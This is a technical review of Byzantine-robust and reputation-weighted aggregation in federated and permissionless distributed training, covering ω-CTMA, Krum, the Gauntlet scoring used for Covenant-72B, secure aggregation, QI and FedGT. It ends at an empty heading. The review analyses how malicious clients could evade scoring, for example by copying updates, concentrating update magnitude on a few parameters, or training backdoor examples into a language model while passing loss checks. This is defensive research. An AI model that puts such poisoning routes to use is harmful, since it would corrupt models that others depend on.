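where $W_H$ and $W_M$ are the total weights of the honest and the malicious clients. The second form shows why one half is the limit. In a weighted geometric median, each client pulls the result towards its own update with a force equal to its weight, however far away that update is. Sending an enormous update therefore doesn't help an attacker, but gaining weight does. As $W_M$ approaches $W_H$, the constant grows without limit.

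Dahan and Levy found that the weighted rules were more accurate than the unweighted ones on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the benefit depends on who holds the weight. In one of their tests, eight of the 17 clients (47%) were malicious but sent only 30% or 40% of the updates. The constant for the median is 81 if every client counts equally, 9 if malicious clients hold 40% of the weight and 3.1 if they hold 30%. If the malicious clients had been the fast ones, the weights would have given them more influence.

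### Weighted CTMA step by step

Dahan and Levy also extended CTMA to weights and called the result ω-CTMA. The server chooses $\lambda$ in advance, as an upper limit on the malicious share, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute an anchor with a weighted robust rule, such as the weighted median.
2. Sort the clients by the distance of their updates from the anchor, closest first.
3. Go down the list, adding up weights, until the sum reaches a share $1-\lambda$ of the total.
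4. Reduce the last client's weight so that the sum is exactly that share, and drop everyone further down.
5. Return the weighted average of the updates that remain.

Dahan and Levy's summary table gives the constant for ω-CTMA as $\lambda\,(1+\frac{\lambda}{1-2\lambda})^2$, omitting numerical factors. They prove a constant of $60\lambda(1+c_\lambda)$, where $c_\lambda$ is the constant for the rule that supplies the anchor. With a weighted median as the anchor, this is smaller than the median's own constant only if malicious clients hold less than about 0.8% of the weight. The theorem thus shows that ω-CTMA's error, unlike the median's, vanishes as the malicious share goes to zero, but not that ω-CTMA is better at the shares a defence usually has to handle.

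Having to choose $\lambda$ is a further difficulty. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) shows what caution costs. If a rule can tolerate $\hat f$ malicious clients but only $f$ are present, *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that its coefficient is at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}.$$

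For ten clients with one attacker, the minimum is 0.125 when the rule is set to tolerate one attacker and 0.8 when it is set to tolerate four. When reputation reduces the attackers' weight, ω-CTMA benefits fully only if the server also lowers $\lambda$, but the server doesn't know the attackers' true share of the weight. The weighted median has no such setting and benefits automatically.

### Ten clients under three sets of reputations

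The table uses the same ten clients as before, whose honest average is 1.0. For ω-CTMA, the server uses the true $\lambda$ in the first two rows and 0.4 in the last. The ω-CTMA constants are the orders of size given in the summary table.

| Weight of each honest / malicious client | $\lambda$ | Constant, weighted median | Constant, ω-CTMA | Result, weighted median | Result, ω-CTMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
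| 1 / 1 | 0.40 | 9 | 3.6 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 1 / 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.44 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 / 1 | 0.57 | none | none | −1.00 | −0.93 |

If reputation weighting cuts each malicious client's weight to a quarter, $\lambda$ falls from 0.4 to 1/7 and the median's constant falls from 9 to 1.44. The proven constant for ω-CTMA falls from 240 to about 21.

In the last row, the honest clients have unusual data, and the score has lowered their weights to 0.5 each, while the attackers' weights stay at 1. The four attackers now hold four sevenths of the weight, so the guarantee, which would have held with equal weights, no longer applies, and both rules follow the attackers.

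A two-to-one advantage for attackers is plausible, since two attackers with identical updates reached it in the earlier example with RFFL.

### How far reputations may differ

An operator can keep the guarantee by limiting the range of the weights. In the worst case, all $f$ attackers have the highest weight and all honest clients have the lowest. The attackers still hold less than half if

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{R_{\min}}<\frac{n-f}{f}.$$

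With one attacker among ten clients, the most trusted client can have almost nine times the weight of the least trusted, but with four attackers this ratio must stay below 1.5.

Staying just inside this limit is not enough, because the constant can still be very large. Suppose weights run from 0.7 to 1 and four of ten clients are malicious. The weighted median's constant is 3.5 if the reputation scores rank every client correctly and 441 if they rank every client wrongly. With weights from 0.8 to 1, the constants are 4.6 and 36. Equal weights give 9 either way, so an operator who uses reputation weights is relying on the scores being mostly right.

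The theorem assumes that $\lambda$ stays below one half, which the operator must ensure. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, criticise this assumption in its original setting. A malicious client can flood the server with updates, so assuming a limit on its share assumes away the main difficulty. The same problem arises when a client can inflate its reputation.

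Their method, Throttle, limits each client's influence directly. A client's first update in a round has weight $1/n$, and later ones have weights $1/q$, $1/q^2$ and so on, where $q$ is greater than 1. However many updates it sends, its total weight in the round stays below

$$\frac1n+\frac1{q-1}.$$

The server also limits the size of each update. A new round begins once every client has reported. If four attackers flood the server while six honest clients report once each, the attackers' total weight stays below the honest clients' only if $q$ is at least 21. A large $q$ makes the method nearly synchronous and loses much of the gain in speed. Throttle limits how many updates count and does not use reputation, but a reputation system could similarly cap each client's share of the weight. With at most $f$ attackers, any cap below $1/(2f)$ keeps their combined share under one half. For four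 attackers this limit is 12.5%, only slightly more than the 10% each of ten clients would have under equal weighting.

### A weighted form of Krum

Dahan and Levy give no weighted version of Krum, and the proofs by Allouah and colleagues and by Bareilles and colleagues count each client once. However, their results hold for any list of updates, including one with repetitions, which is enough to construct a weighted Krum. If the weights are whole numbers, the server can enter each client's update as many times as its weight and run ordinary Krum on the longer list.

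In the second row of the table, weights of 1 and 0.25 are equivalent to 4 and 1. The list then has 28 entries, of which four are malicious. Allouah and colleagues' limit for Krum is

$$\kappa\le 6\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f},$$

which falls from 18 with equal weights to 7.2. Bareilles and colleagues replace the factor 6 by $(\sqrt2+1)^2\approx5.83$, which gives 17.5 and 7.0. The limit now applies to the distance from the weighted honest average. The server still has to tell Krum how many entries might be malicious, just as it has to choose $\lambda$ for ω-CTMA.

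The copies also make Krum more likely to select a client with a high weight, even if another client's update is more central. A client's copies lie at distance zero from one another, so having more of them lowers its score. This would favour trusted clients, but it would give the same advantage to an attacker with an inflated reputation.

R2-NNM differs because Multi-Krum counts each client's mix once, regardless of the client's reputation. The proof for NNM assumes equal weights within groups of $n-f$ clients, so it does not cover R2-NNM.

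### When the weights depend on the updates

Dahan and Levy weight each client by the number of updates it has sent, which depends on its speed. They assume that delays are independent of the data the clients sample, so an honest client's weight is independent of the random error in its update. A reputation usually depends on that error, because the server computes the reputation from the updates.

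Within a single round, the server can calculate the weights from the updates it has just received. Dahan and Levy's proof for the two weighted medians holds for any fixed set of updates and weights and doesn't assume independence, so the result stays close to the weighted honest average as long as $\lambda$ is below one half.

Over many rounds, the weighted average of the honest clients can become biased. Suppose ten honest clients draw from the same data, and in each round a different one sends 10 while the others send 0. The correct average is 1. If a score reduces the outlier's weight to 0.25 and leaves the other weights at 1, the weighted average is about 0.27 in every round, even though nobody is attacking. More rounds do not correct this error, because it is always in the same direction.

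Using only reputations from earlier rounds would solve the problem in this example, because they contain no information about which client will send 10 next. But it would not fully restore Dahan and Levy's convergence theorem, because each update in their method includes errors from the client's earlier gradients, and an old reputation may depend on those same errors.

### What happens to clients with rare data

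Dahan and Levy's theorem on asynchronous training also assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. Any weighted average of honest updates then points in the right direction on average, whichever clients have the most weight. When their data distributions differ, changing the weights changes what the model learns.

Suppose five honest clients send 0 and a sixth, also honest but with rare data, sends 6. Their plain average is 1. If the sixth client's reputation falls to 0.1 while the others keep 1, the weighted average is 0.12. The honest variance also falls, from 5 to 0.69, so for the same constant the permitted error is about seven times smaller. This tighter bound makes the rule look safer, but it limits the error in estimating an average that hardly includes the sixth client.

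Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, start from the opposite concern. They point out that removing malicious clients can leave some labels with few examples, and that equal weights for the remaining clients then neglect those labels. Their server learns the weights together with the model by solving

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\ \sum_i w_i f_i(\theta),$$

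where $f_i(\theta)$ is client $i$'s loss under the model parameters $\theta$. The weights sum to 1, none may exceed a cap $t$, and at most $s$ clients may have a weight above zero. The method has its own proofs of resilience and convergence, so it closes part of the gap for weights that depend on the updates. But those proofs cover the weights that this procedure produces, and an operator cannot substitute reputations from another source.

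In a run with ten clients, four of them malicious, the learned weights consistently suppressed the attackers. The cap alone does not ensure this. With a cap of 1/6 and six clients kept, the four attackers could hold two thirds of the weight if the learning step kept them all. Attackers may also raise their own weights by reporting falsely low losses.

The same formula makes it doubtful that the method protects clients with rare data. In each step, the server lowers a client's weight in proportion to its loss and raises the weight if the client's gradient agrees with the weighted average of the others. A client with rare data is likely to have a high loss and an unusual gradient, so it could lose weight for both reasons. Parsa and colleagues report higher accuracy than existing robust methods when data is very uneven, but average accuracy can be higher even when the model is worse for one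 such client.

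## Scoring unknown participants in a live language-model training run: Gauntlet and Covenant-72B

In nearly all the experiments so far, the experimenters chose the attackers. Gauntlet is a scoring system for live training runs that anyone can join over the internet, so nobody knows who is honest. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and a run that trained a 1.2-billion-parameter language model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a later run that trained a 72-billion-parameter model. Both runs used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency, TAO.

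### Pooling computers instead of data

A training round resembles one in federated learning, but the clients pool computing power rather than private data. The training text comes from public web pages, and the system assigns each client a portion of it every round.

Public data makes scoring much easier. A validator, which scores the clients, can test an update on the same text that the client should have trained on. Hospitals would not allow this with their private data. The validator also has an almost unlimited validation set. Because all clients draw on the same source, an honest client is less likely to look suspicious merely because its data is unusual.

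Each client uploads its update to cloud storage that all the others can read, the validator announces which updates count, and every client applies the same average to its own copy of the model, so no central server is needed to merge the updates. Open storage makes cheating easier. A client can copy someone else's update before the round closes, or register several times and send the same update under each name.

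### From an update to a score

The validator tests each update separately. If $\theta$ is the shared model, $u_i$ the client's update and $L(\theta, D)$ the model's loss on some text $D$, the client's loss score is

$$s_i(D) = L(\theta, D) - L\big(\theta + \beta\,\mathrm{sign}(u_i),\, D\big).$$

A harmful update gets a negative score. Zeno uses nearly the same test, but it also penalises updates with a large norm. Gauntlet uses only the signs of the update's entries, because the 1.2-billion-parameter run also reduced the combined update to signs. The step size $\beta$ is smaller than the one used in training, since a single client's update is noisier than an average of many.

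A second test looks for clients that skip their work. The validator compares the loss score on the client's assigned text $D_i$ with the score on random text, and keeps a running average of which is higher:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \gamma\mu_i + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(s_i(D_i) - s_i(D_{\text{rand}})\big).$$

Training on a text usually lowers the loss on that text more than on other text, so an honest client should pass most comparisons. A client that passes nine out of ten settles at $\mu_i = 0.8$. A copied update comes from training on someone else's text, so it passes about half its comparisons and $\mu_i$ stays near zero. A forecast of the shared model, like the one in ACE, should also score near zero because it isn't tied to any particular text.

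However, the comparison ignores the size of the difference, so a client could probably pass by copying a good update and adding a little training on its own assigned text. There appears to be no published attack of this kind on Gauntlet, and Lidin and colleagues report no test with copying clients. In the 72-billion-parameter run, the assigned portions could overlap, and even a plain copy would be harder to detect if both clients had the same text.

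The validator also runs fast checks on many more clients. An update must arrive on time and in the right format. Each client also sends two values from every block of its model's parameters, which the validator compares with its own copy. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, every round moved each parameter up or down by exactly the learning rate, so the average difference divided by that rate roughly gives the number of rounds the client is out of step. An estimate above three counts as a failure. This check can detect faults, but a dishonest client can pass it by looking up the correct values and reporting those. Each failure multiplies $\mu_i$ by 0.75, so five in a row reduce it by about three quarters.

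### The OpenSkill rating and the choice of clients

Loss scores vary so much between rounds that the same client, working the same way, can get very different results in two successive rounds. Clients' ranking within a round is more reliable. Lidin and colleagues therefore use OpenSkill, a rating system similar to the one used in chess but designed for games with many players. The validator treats the clients it tests in a round as players in one match, ranks them by their loss scores on random text, and raises or lowers their ratings accordingly.

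Using only the order removes much of the noise but discards information about how harmful each update is. A client that ranks last loses the same rating whether its update was slightly worse than the others or would have ruined the model.

The client's final score is its rating multiplied by $\mu_i$. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the 15 clients with the highest scores each had a weight of 1/15 in the average and the rest were excluded, so reputation affected only which clients were included. Because the list always had 15 places, if only ten honest clients had been available, the other five places would have gone to dishonest clients.

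The validators could test only five clients per round, so at least ten of the 15 updates in each average entered without a loss test, because of their clients' records. A client with a good record could send a harmful update with a fair chance that no validator would test it that round.

Each client is paid in proportion to the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score. Lidin and colleagues chose the square so that one strong client would earn more than several weak ones, which discourages people from splitting their hardware between accounts. But because the lowest score is subtracted, a weak client can gain by registering a second client that does nothing. If three clients score 10, 11 and 12, they receive 0%, 20% and 80% of the money. If the weakest adds a client that scores 0, the three shares become 27%, 33% and 39%. This trick may gain little in a busy run, because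 newcomers start at zero and so already bring down the lowest score.

### Why the updates are normalised

A client's reputation falls only after the client has misbehaved, and one enormous update can ruin the model before then. The loss score cannot detect an update's size because it uses only the update's signs, which stay the same even if the update is multiplied by a million. Lidin and colleagues write that badly scaled updates often score poorly, but under their procedure, scaling a whole update uniformly does not change its loss score.

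In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, clients therefore rescaled every update to length 1 before averaging, then kept only the signs of the result. Taking signs limits the size of the step, and rescaling prevents one very large update from determining its direction. Suppose a model has one parameter, 14 clients send 1 and an attacker sends −1,000. The sign of the raw sum is −1, but after rescaling the sum is 13 and its sign is +1.

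With many parameters, an attacker can still concentrate its length on a few of them. Leaving aside the compression of updates, suppose a model has $n$ parameters and 14 honest clients agree completely, each sending entries of size $1/\sqrt n$. An attacker that puts nearly all its length into $m$ entries outvotes them on those entries if

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m} > \frac{14}{\sqrt n}, \quad\text{that is, if } m < \frac{n}{196}.$$

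In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, that is about six million. The attacker could fill the other entries with tiny values with the correct signs. The attacker's loss score would then be based on an update that is more than 99% honest, but almost all of the attacker's effect on the average would come from the harmful part. The compression makes this attack harder to construct, and nobody has reported trying it.

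The Covenant-72B run averaged the updates without reducing the result to signs. Lidin and colleagues scaled each update relative to the round's median length so that long updates would not dominate the average, which is also why FLARE clips them. If every update is scaled to the median length, one attacker among 20 clients can move the average by at most a tenth of that length. The 2025 paper reports that normalising greatly reduced the effect of malicious clients and did not slow training when all clients cooperated, but it gives no figures.

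### The run with 1.2 billion parameters

The first run lasted 20,000 rounds. Lidin and colleagues compared the resulting model with one of the same size that they trained conventionally, using 15 workers and 120 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The two models scored about the same on three standard tests: 51.0% each on HellaSwag, 71.4% against 71.9% on PIQA, and 59.2% against 58.9% on ARC-Easy.

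During the first half of the run, the open model's loss fell faster than the conventional model's. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that payment encouraged clients to process more text or tune their settings. But they could only estimate that clients used between 100 and 200 billion tokens of text. If the clients used 200 billion, the open run needed two thirds more text than the conventional run for a similar result.

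The controlled simulations had three clients. One followed the standard procedure, one trained on twice as much text, and one paused for three rounds and then continued with an outdated model. Their loss scores fluctuated, but the OpenSkill ratings soon placed the client with more text first and the outdated one last. These results support using OpenSkill to rank honest clients and detect a common fault, but none of the three clients copied an update, falsified its work or tried to damage the model.

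### Covenant-72B

The larger run used about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants could join without approval, but each client needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which limited who could take part. Clients trained for 20 minutes per round, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed by a factor of more than 146.

The table compares the result with two models trained in data centres and with INTELLECT-1, which approved participants trained over the internet. MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, ARC-Challenge has school science questions, and HellaSwag has descriptions of everyday situations to complete.

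| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| MMLU (%) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (%) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |

Covenant-72B matches the two data-centre models overall, though its lead on MMLU comes from a short final phase of training on better data, which raised its score from 62.5%. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and in *ImportAI 449* (2026) Jack Clark judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was old-fashioned by 2026. He thought the real novelty was how the participants had trained it.

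On average, 24.4 clients submitted updates in each round and 16.9 entered the average, out of a maximum of 20. The system left out 7.5 clients per round, nearly a third, even though about three places stayed empty. This suggests that the checks rejected many of them and that the limit of 20 was not the only reason. Lidin and colleagues mention low quality and suspected copying as grounds for exclusion but do not say how often each occurred. The figures also do not distinguish between a crashed computer, a late upload and a deliberate attack.

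At least 70 identities contributed during the run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower limit on the number of participants, because an identity can change hands. But one company can also hold several identities, so there could have been fewer than 70 independent participants.

The run shows that an open group of clients can produce a good model at this scale. It is weaker evidence that Gauntlet stops attackers, since there may not have been any. A client that wanted money had little reason to ruin the model. No comparison run used randomly chosen clients, so it is unclear how much the scores contributed.

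A backdoor could leave the loss score almost unchanged, as it could with Shapley values. Gauntlet rewards clients for training on more text than it assigns and does not check what the extra text contains, so an attacker could do its assigned work honestly and also train on backdoor examples. Neither paper reports a test of this attack.

### The same scores under different rules

For a given shared model and set of updates, Gauntlet's scores do not depend on how clients combine the updates. The scores therefore carry over between aggregation rules more easily than Shapley values do, but they can miss what an update contributes in combination with others.

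Suppose a model has two parameters that start at (0, 0), and their best values are (1, 1). Quality is measured as the reduction in squared error. Fourteen clients send the update (1, 0) and a fifteenth sends (0, 1). Each update alone lowers the error from 2 to 1, so all the clients get the same loss score. The table shows how much including one client improves the combined model.

| Rule | Error of the combined model | Gain from the fifteenth client | Gain from any one of the others |
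|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Signs of the average | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The fifteenth client contributes nothing under the median but is essential under the sign rule. In practice the clients train on similar text, so their updates should differ less than in this example. Copied updates are a more serious problem, because the loss score gives each copy full credit and only the assigned-data check guards against this.

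An operator could in principle use Gauntlet to choose the clients and then apply a robust rule. Fifteen clients are enough for Krum to tolerate six attackers. Neither run did this, and the compression in the Covenant-72B run would make it difficult. Each client sent only 64 of every 4,096 entries. If 20 clients chose their entries independently, each entry would receive a value from 0.3 clients on average. The median would then be zero almost everywhere, and the model would barely learn. Krum would also have trouble, because honest updates with few entries in common would be nearly at right angles and so about equally far apart. Two attackers who sent identical updates would have the lowest scores, so Krum would select one of their updates.

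Changing the aggregation rule would also require every client to switch at the same time, because a client that combines the updates differently from the validator ends up with a different model and fails the synchronisation check.

### Reliance on validators

Bittensor has several validators, each of which must hold a stake in TAO. A procedure called Yuma consensus combines their scores to set payments. It takes the median of the scores, weighted by stake, and cuts back scores too far from it. As with the weighted median of Dahan and Levy, the protection depends on honest parties holding more than half the weight.

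That weight was concentrated in a few accounts when Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined the network's 64 subnets, the separate markets into which Bittensor is divided. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, less than 1% of accounts could form a majority by combining their stake. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, and their data ends in February 2025, just before a major change to the network. Their results therefore point to a risk in the design but don't measure how stake was distributed during the Covenant-72B run.

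Yuma consensus did not protect the choice of clients in the 1.2-billion-parameter run. For simplicity, Lidin and colleagues let the validator with the largest stake supply both the list of 15 clients and the saved copies of the model for newcomers. That validator, if dishonest, could have filled the list with accomplices. Lidin and colleagues say later versions could share this role among validators.

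The payments also depend on whoever controls the network. In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind the Covenant-72B run, left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder who also co-wrote the Gauntlet paper, of controlling the network and suspending payments to the company's subnets, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves denied having the power to suspend them.

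### Later runs without Gauntlet

Bittensor's next run on the same subnet, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, dropped merging. Each participant trained a complete model, starting from the current best one. A challenger replaced the current best model only if its loss on the same randomly chosen texts was lower by a set margin, with a statistical test at the 0.001 level. Between June and August 2026, 203 of 2,163 challengers won. Chance alone would account for only about two of those wins.

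This removes the gap between the score and the result, because people use the same model that passed the test. It also removes any protection that averaging would give. A challenger with a slightly lower loss and a hidden backdoor would replace the champion outright, and later challengers would start from the backdoored model.

Part of the reason for the change was economic. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap* reports that token prices and the cost of B200 processors left participants in the 72-billion-parameter run little room to improve, and their performance did not keep rising the way it had in smaller runs. TAO Daily's *teutonic sn3 is cooking a 24b looped transformer* blames the requirement that participants use identical hardware, which reduced the competition to who could afford the most computing time.

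*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) relies on screening participants instead of scoring them. Over 40 days, 330 contributing machines helped to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters. A central service checked that each machine was running unmodified software and issued a signed credential, which it could decline to renew if the machine misbehaved. The machines then averaged their parameters, weighted by the number of examples each had processed. Training recovered when Avraham and colleagues deliberately disconnected machines in the middle of an exchange. But a client that got past the software check could send false parameters, with no test like Gauntlet's loss score to detect them, so the security of the run depends heavily on that check and on the company that operates it.

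## Scoring clients when the server cannot see individual updates

Gauntlet's participants could all read one another's updates. Clients such as phones and hospitals usually have to keep their updates private, because an update can reveal the data behind it. In a word-prediction model, some parameters change only if the client typed a particular word, so a server that sees one phone's update can work out which words the phone's owner recently typed. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates.

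### How the masks cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) hides each client's update with random numbers. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. All sums wrap around at a fixed value $R$, as hours do on a clock. Suppose $R = 100$, and clients A, B and C have one-parameter updates of 3, 5 and 4. A and B share the number 61, A and C share 17, and B and C share 88.

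| Client | Update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +61 +17 | 81 |
| B | 5 | −61 +88 | 32 |
| C | 4 | −17 −88 | 99 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 212, which wraps to 12 |

The server gets the correct sum but can't work out each client's update. Updates of 10, 1 and 1 would have produced the same three messages if the shared numbers had been 71, 0 and 2. However, if A and B pool their updates, they can subtract them from the sum to recover C's.

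If a phone loses its connection halfway through, its masks no longer cancel. Clients therefore split the secrets that generate their masks into shares beforehand, so that enough of the remaining clients can reconstruct a missing client's secret. A second mask stops the server from exposing a client's update by falsely reporting that the client dropped out. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) reports 73% extra communication for 1,024 clients and about a million parameters. With 1,000 clients and 100,000 parameters, the server needed 5 seconds if everyone stayed and almost seven minutes if 30% dropped out.

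### What the server can no longer do

The server sees only the sum of the updates, so it can't compute the pairwise distances that Krum needs or sort each parameter's values to find the median. It also can't clip long updates, which was the main protection for reputation-weighted averages. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't check what clients send, so a malicious client could, for instance, double its real values. Because $R$ has to be large enough for the sum of all $n$ updates, one client can even enter a value about $n$ times the honest maximum.

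The server also cannot enforce reputation weights. It could ask each client to multiply its update by an assigned weight before masking, but a client with a low weight could ignore the instruction. The server can still use reputation to decide which clients to invite and which to pay.

Ordinary Shapley values cannot be computed either. The server has access only to the shared model before and after the round. Each client can also compute the model with its own update alone, and the model with everyone's update except its own. For nine clients, these models cover only 20 of the 512 groups that ordinary Shapley values require.

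### QI: judging clients by the rounds they joined

*Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Pejó, Tótth and Biczók, 2020) scores clients without seeing their individual updates. Its method, QI, needs a validation set, a list of who took part in each round, and a server that chooses a different random group of clients every time.

A model normally improves less and less as training goes on, and QI looks for exceptions. If $\omega_t$ is the gain in accuracy in round $t$, the server applies three rules:

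1. If $\omega_t > \omega_{t-1}$, every client in round $t$ gains a point.
2. In the same case, every client in round $t-1$ loses a point.
3. If $\omega_t < 0$, every client in round $t$ loses a point.

Suppose clients A and B take part in a first round that gains 5 points, C and D in a second that gains 3, A and E in a third that gains 4, and B and C in a fourth that loses 1. The third round beats the second, so the scores of A and E rise by one and those of C and D fall by one. The scores of B and C then fall by one for the fourth round. C ends with −2, which looks suspicious, but B and D each end with −1 only because they shared a round with C. It would take many more rounds with different partners to clear them.

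The experiments ran for 100 rounds. An attacker reversed its gradient, and a free-rider sent zeros. The table gives average final scores on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network. Honest clients' scores are negative because two of the three scoring rules subtract points.

| Clients (chosen per round) | Honest clients | Attacker | Honest clients | Free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2) | −4.8 | −27.8 | −4.5 | −25.0 |
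| 25 (5) | −7.1 | −26.3 | −7.8 | −14.3 |
| 100 (10) | −10.2 | −14.9 | −10.2 | −9.4 |

QI clearly separates cheaters from honest clients in a small federation, but with 100 clients, the free-rider scored slightly better than the honest ones. At that size, each client takes part in only about ten rounds and shares the credit or blame for each round with nine others.

Pejó and colleagues also used QI's scores during training. Because they couldn't weight individual updates, they multiplied each round's combined update by the average weight of that round's clients. Accuracy rose more smoothly and ended higher. But this shrinks the honest updates in a suspicious group along with the bad one.

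QI could run alongside any aggregation rule because it uses only the aggregated model. A robust rule would weaken its signal, however, because excluding an attacker's update also prevents the drop in accuracy that QI measures. Pejó and colleagues regard QI as a privacy leak as well as a tool. The simplest way to stop the leak is to have every client join every round, as hospitals and companies usually do, but QI then cannot score clients because participation does not vary between rounds.

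### FedGT: pooled testing

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) borrows an idea from medical screening, where laboratories test several people's samples mixed together. The server puts clients into overlapping groups and runs secure aggregation within each one. It then tests each group's model and works out which clients best explain the pattern of bad results.

With five clients, for example, one group could contain clients 1, 2 and 4, and another could contain clients 2, 3 and 5. If only the first group's model is bad, client 2 is cleared and clients 1 and 4 become suspects. If both models are bad, client 2 is the simplest explanation, but a different attacker in each group would produce the same result.

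In FedGT's main experiments, 15 clients formed eight overlapping groups of four. The server tested each group's model on 100 images, clustered the groups by the result and by the model's last layer, and treated the best cluster as clean. It then computed how likely each client was to be malicious, assuming 5% of tests were wrong. One version of FedGT excludes every client whose likelihood is above a threshold, while the other estimates the number of attackers and excludes that many clients.

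The table shows an attack on CIFAR-10 in which malicious clients labelled horses as deer. Each figure is the percentage of horse pictures that the final model classified as deer. RFA approximates the geometric median through a series of secure sums, so it also keeps individual updates hidden.

| Malicious clients | No defence | RFA | FedGT, estimated number | FedGT, threshold | Attackers known and removed |
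|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 17.6 | 11.1 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 38.4 | 25.2 | 18.6 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

FedGT ran its test only once, in the fifth of 30 rounds, and that round needed about twice the usual communication. RFA needs three times the usual communication in every round. The threshold version of FedGT also excluded honest clients, and with five attackers its overall accuracy was 76.5%, below the 78.1% with no defence. When five attackers instead shifted all their labels by one class, RFA reached 78.5%, compared with 76.8% and 71.7% for the two versions of FedGT. A robust aggregation rule can therefore protect the model better than a detector, but RFA does not tell the operator which clients should lose reputation.

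### Larger groups hide more and show less

An attacker in a group of $k$ clients contributes only $1/k$ of the group's average. Random differences between clients also shrink, but only by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so the attacker's signal is $\sqrt{k}$ times weaker relative to the noise than it would be alone. In a group of four, it is half as strong. Larger groups are also less likely to be free of attackers. If five of 15 clients are malicious, a random group of four has a 15% chance of containing none of them, so on average only about one of the eight groups would have no attackers.

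Small groups weaken privacy, and overlaps between groups can weaken it further. If the server knows the sum for A, B and C and the sum for A and B, it can subtract one from the other to get C's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that FedGT gives a client the same privacy as secure aggregation among $r$ clients, where $r$ is the smallest number of clients whose combined update the server can work out by adding and subtracting group sums. In their design for 15 clients, $r$ is 4.

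That proof covers only the group sums, and excluding a client can reveal more. Suppose both groups in the five-client example test badly, and the server excludes client 2. If the server then collects the sum for clients 1, 3, 4 and 5 from the same round, it can subtract that sum from the total of the two group sums. The result is exactly twice client 2's update, so the server can recover the update even if client 2 was honest and wrongly excluded.

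### Detect & Score: testing in every round

In *Detect & Score*, Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025) combined QI and FedGT for federations in which every client joins every round. FedGT's groups replace QI's random selection. The server forms new groups each round and applies QI's comparisons to groups in the same round and in neighbouring rounds. As a baseline, they also ran FedGT in every round and added up its results.

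The table gives F1 scores (1 is perfect) for detecting clients that shifted their labels, among 15 clients over 20 rounds. Cosine similarity requires the individual updates, so its scores show how well a server could detect these clients without secure aggregation.

| Data | Attackers | QI, every round | FedGT, every round | QI, best single round | FedGT, best single round | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
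| CIFAR-10, even | 5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 1 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 5 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Skin lesions, uneven | 5 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

Memory helps a great deal here, more clearly than in most of the reputation systems with visible updates. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, QI's simple points beat cosine similarity for every number of attackers tested, probably because an honest client with unusual data sends updates in an unusual direction without making its groups much worse. On the skin lesion data, cosine similarity did better with one or three attackers, and QI with five or seven.

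In a second experiment, Xhemrishi and colleagues gave the clients different amounts of label noise and checked whether the scores ranked them correctly. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, the rank correlation (1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one) was 0.79 for QI, 0.61 for leave-one-out and 0.43 for FedGT. They conclude that QI outperforms leave-one-out, but with even data leave-one-out did better (0.996 against 0.944 for QI).

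The extra rounds provide the repeated observations of each client that a reputation needs, but they also weaken clients' privacy. Xhemrishi and colleagues warn that clients' models hardly change between rounds late in training, so the server can combine group sums from different rounds almost as if they came from the same round. With eight groups per round, two rounds give 16 sums for 15 clients. If the groups differ enough and the models stay nearly the same, the server can approximately recover every client's model.

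### Asking clients to measure themselves

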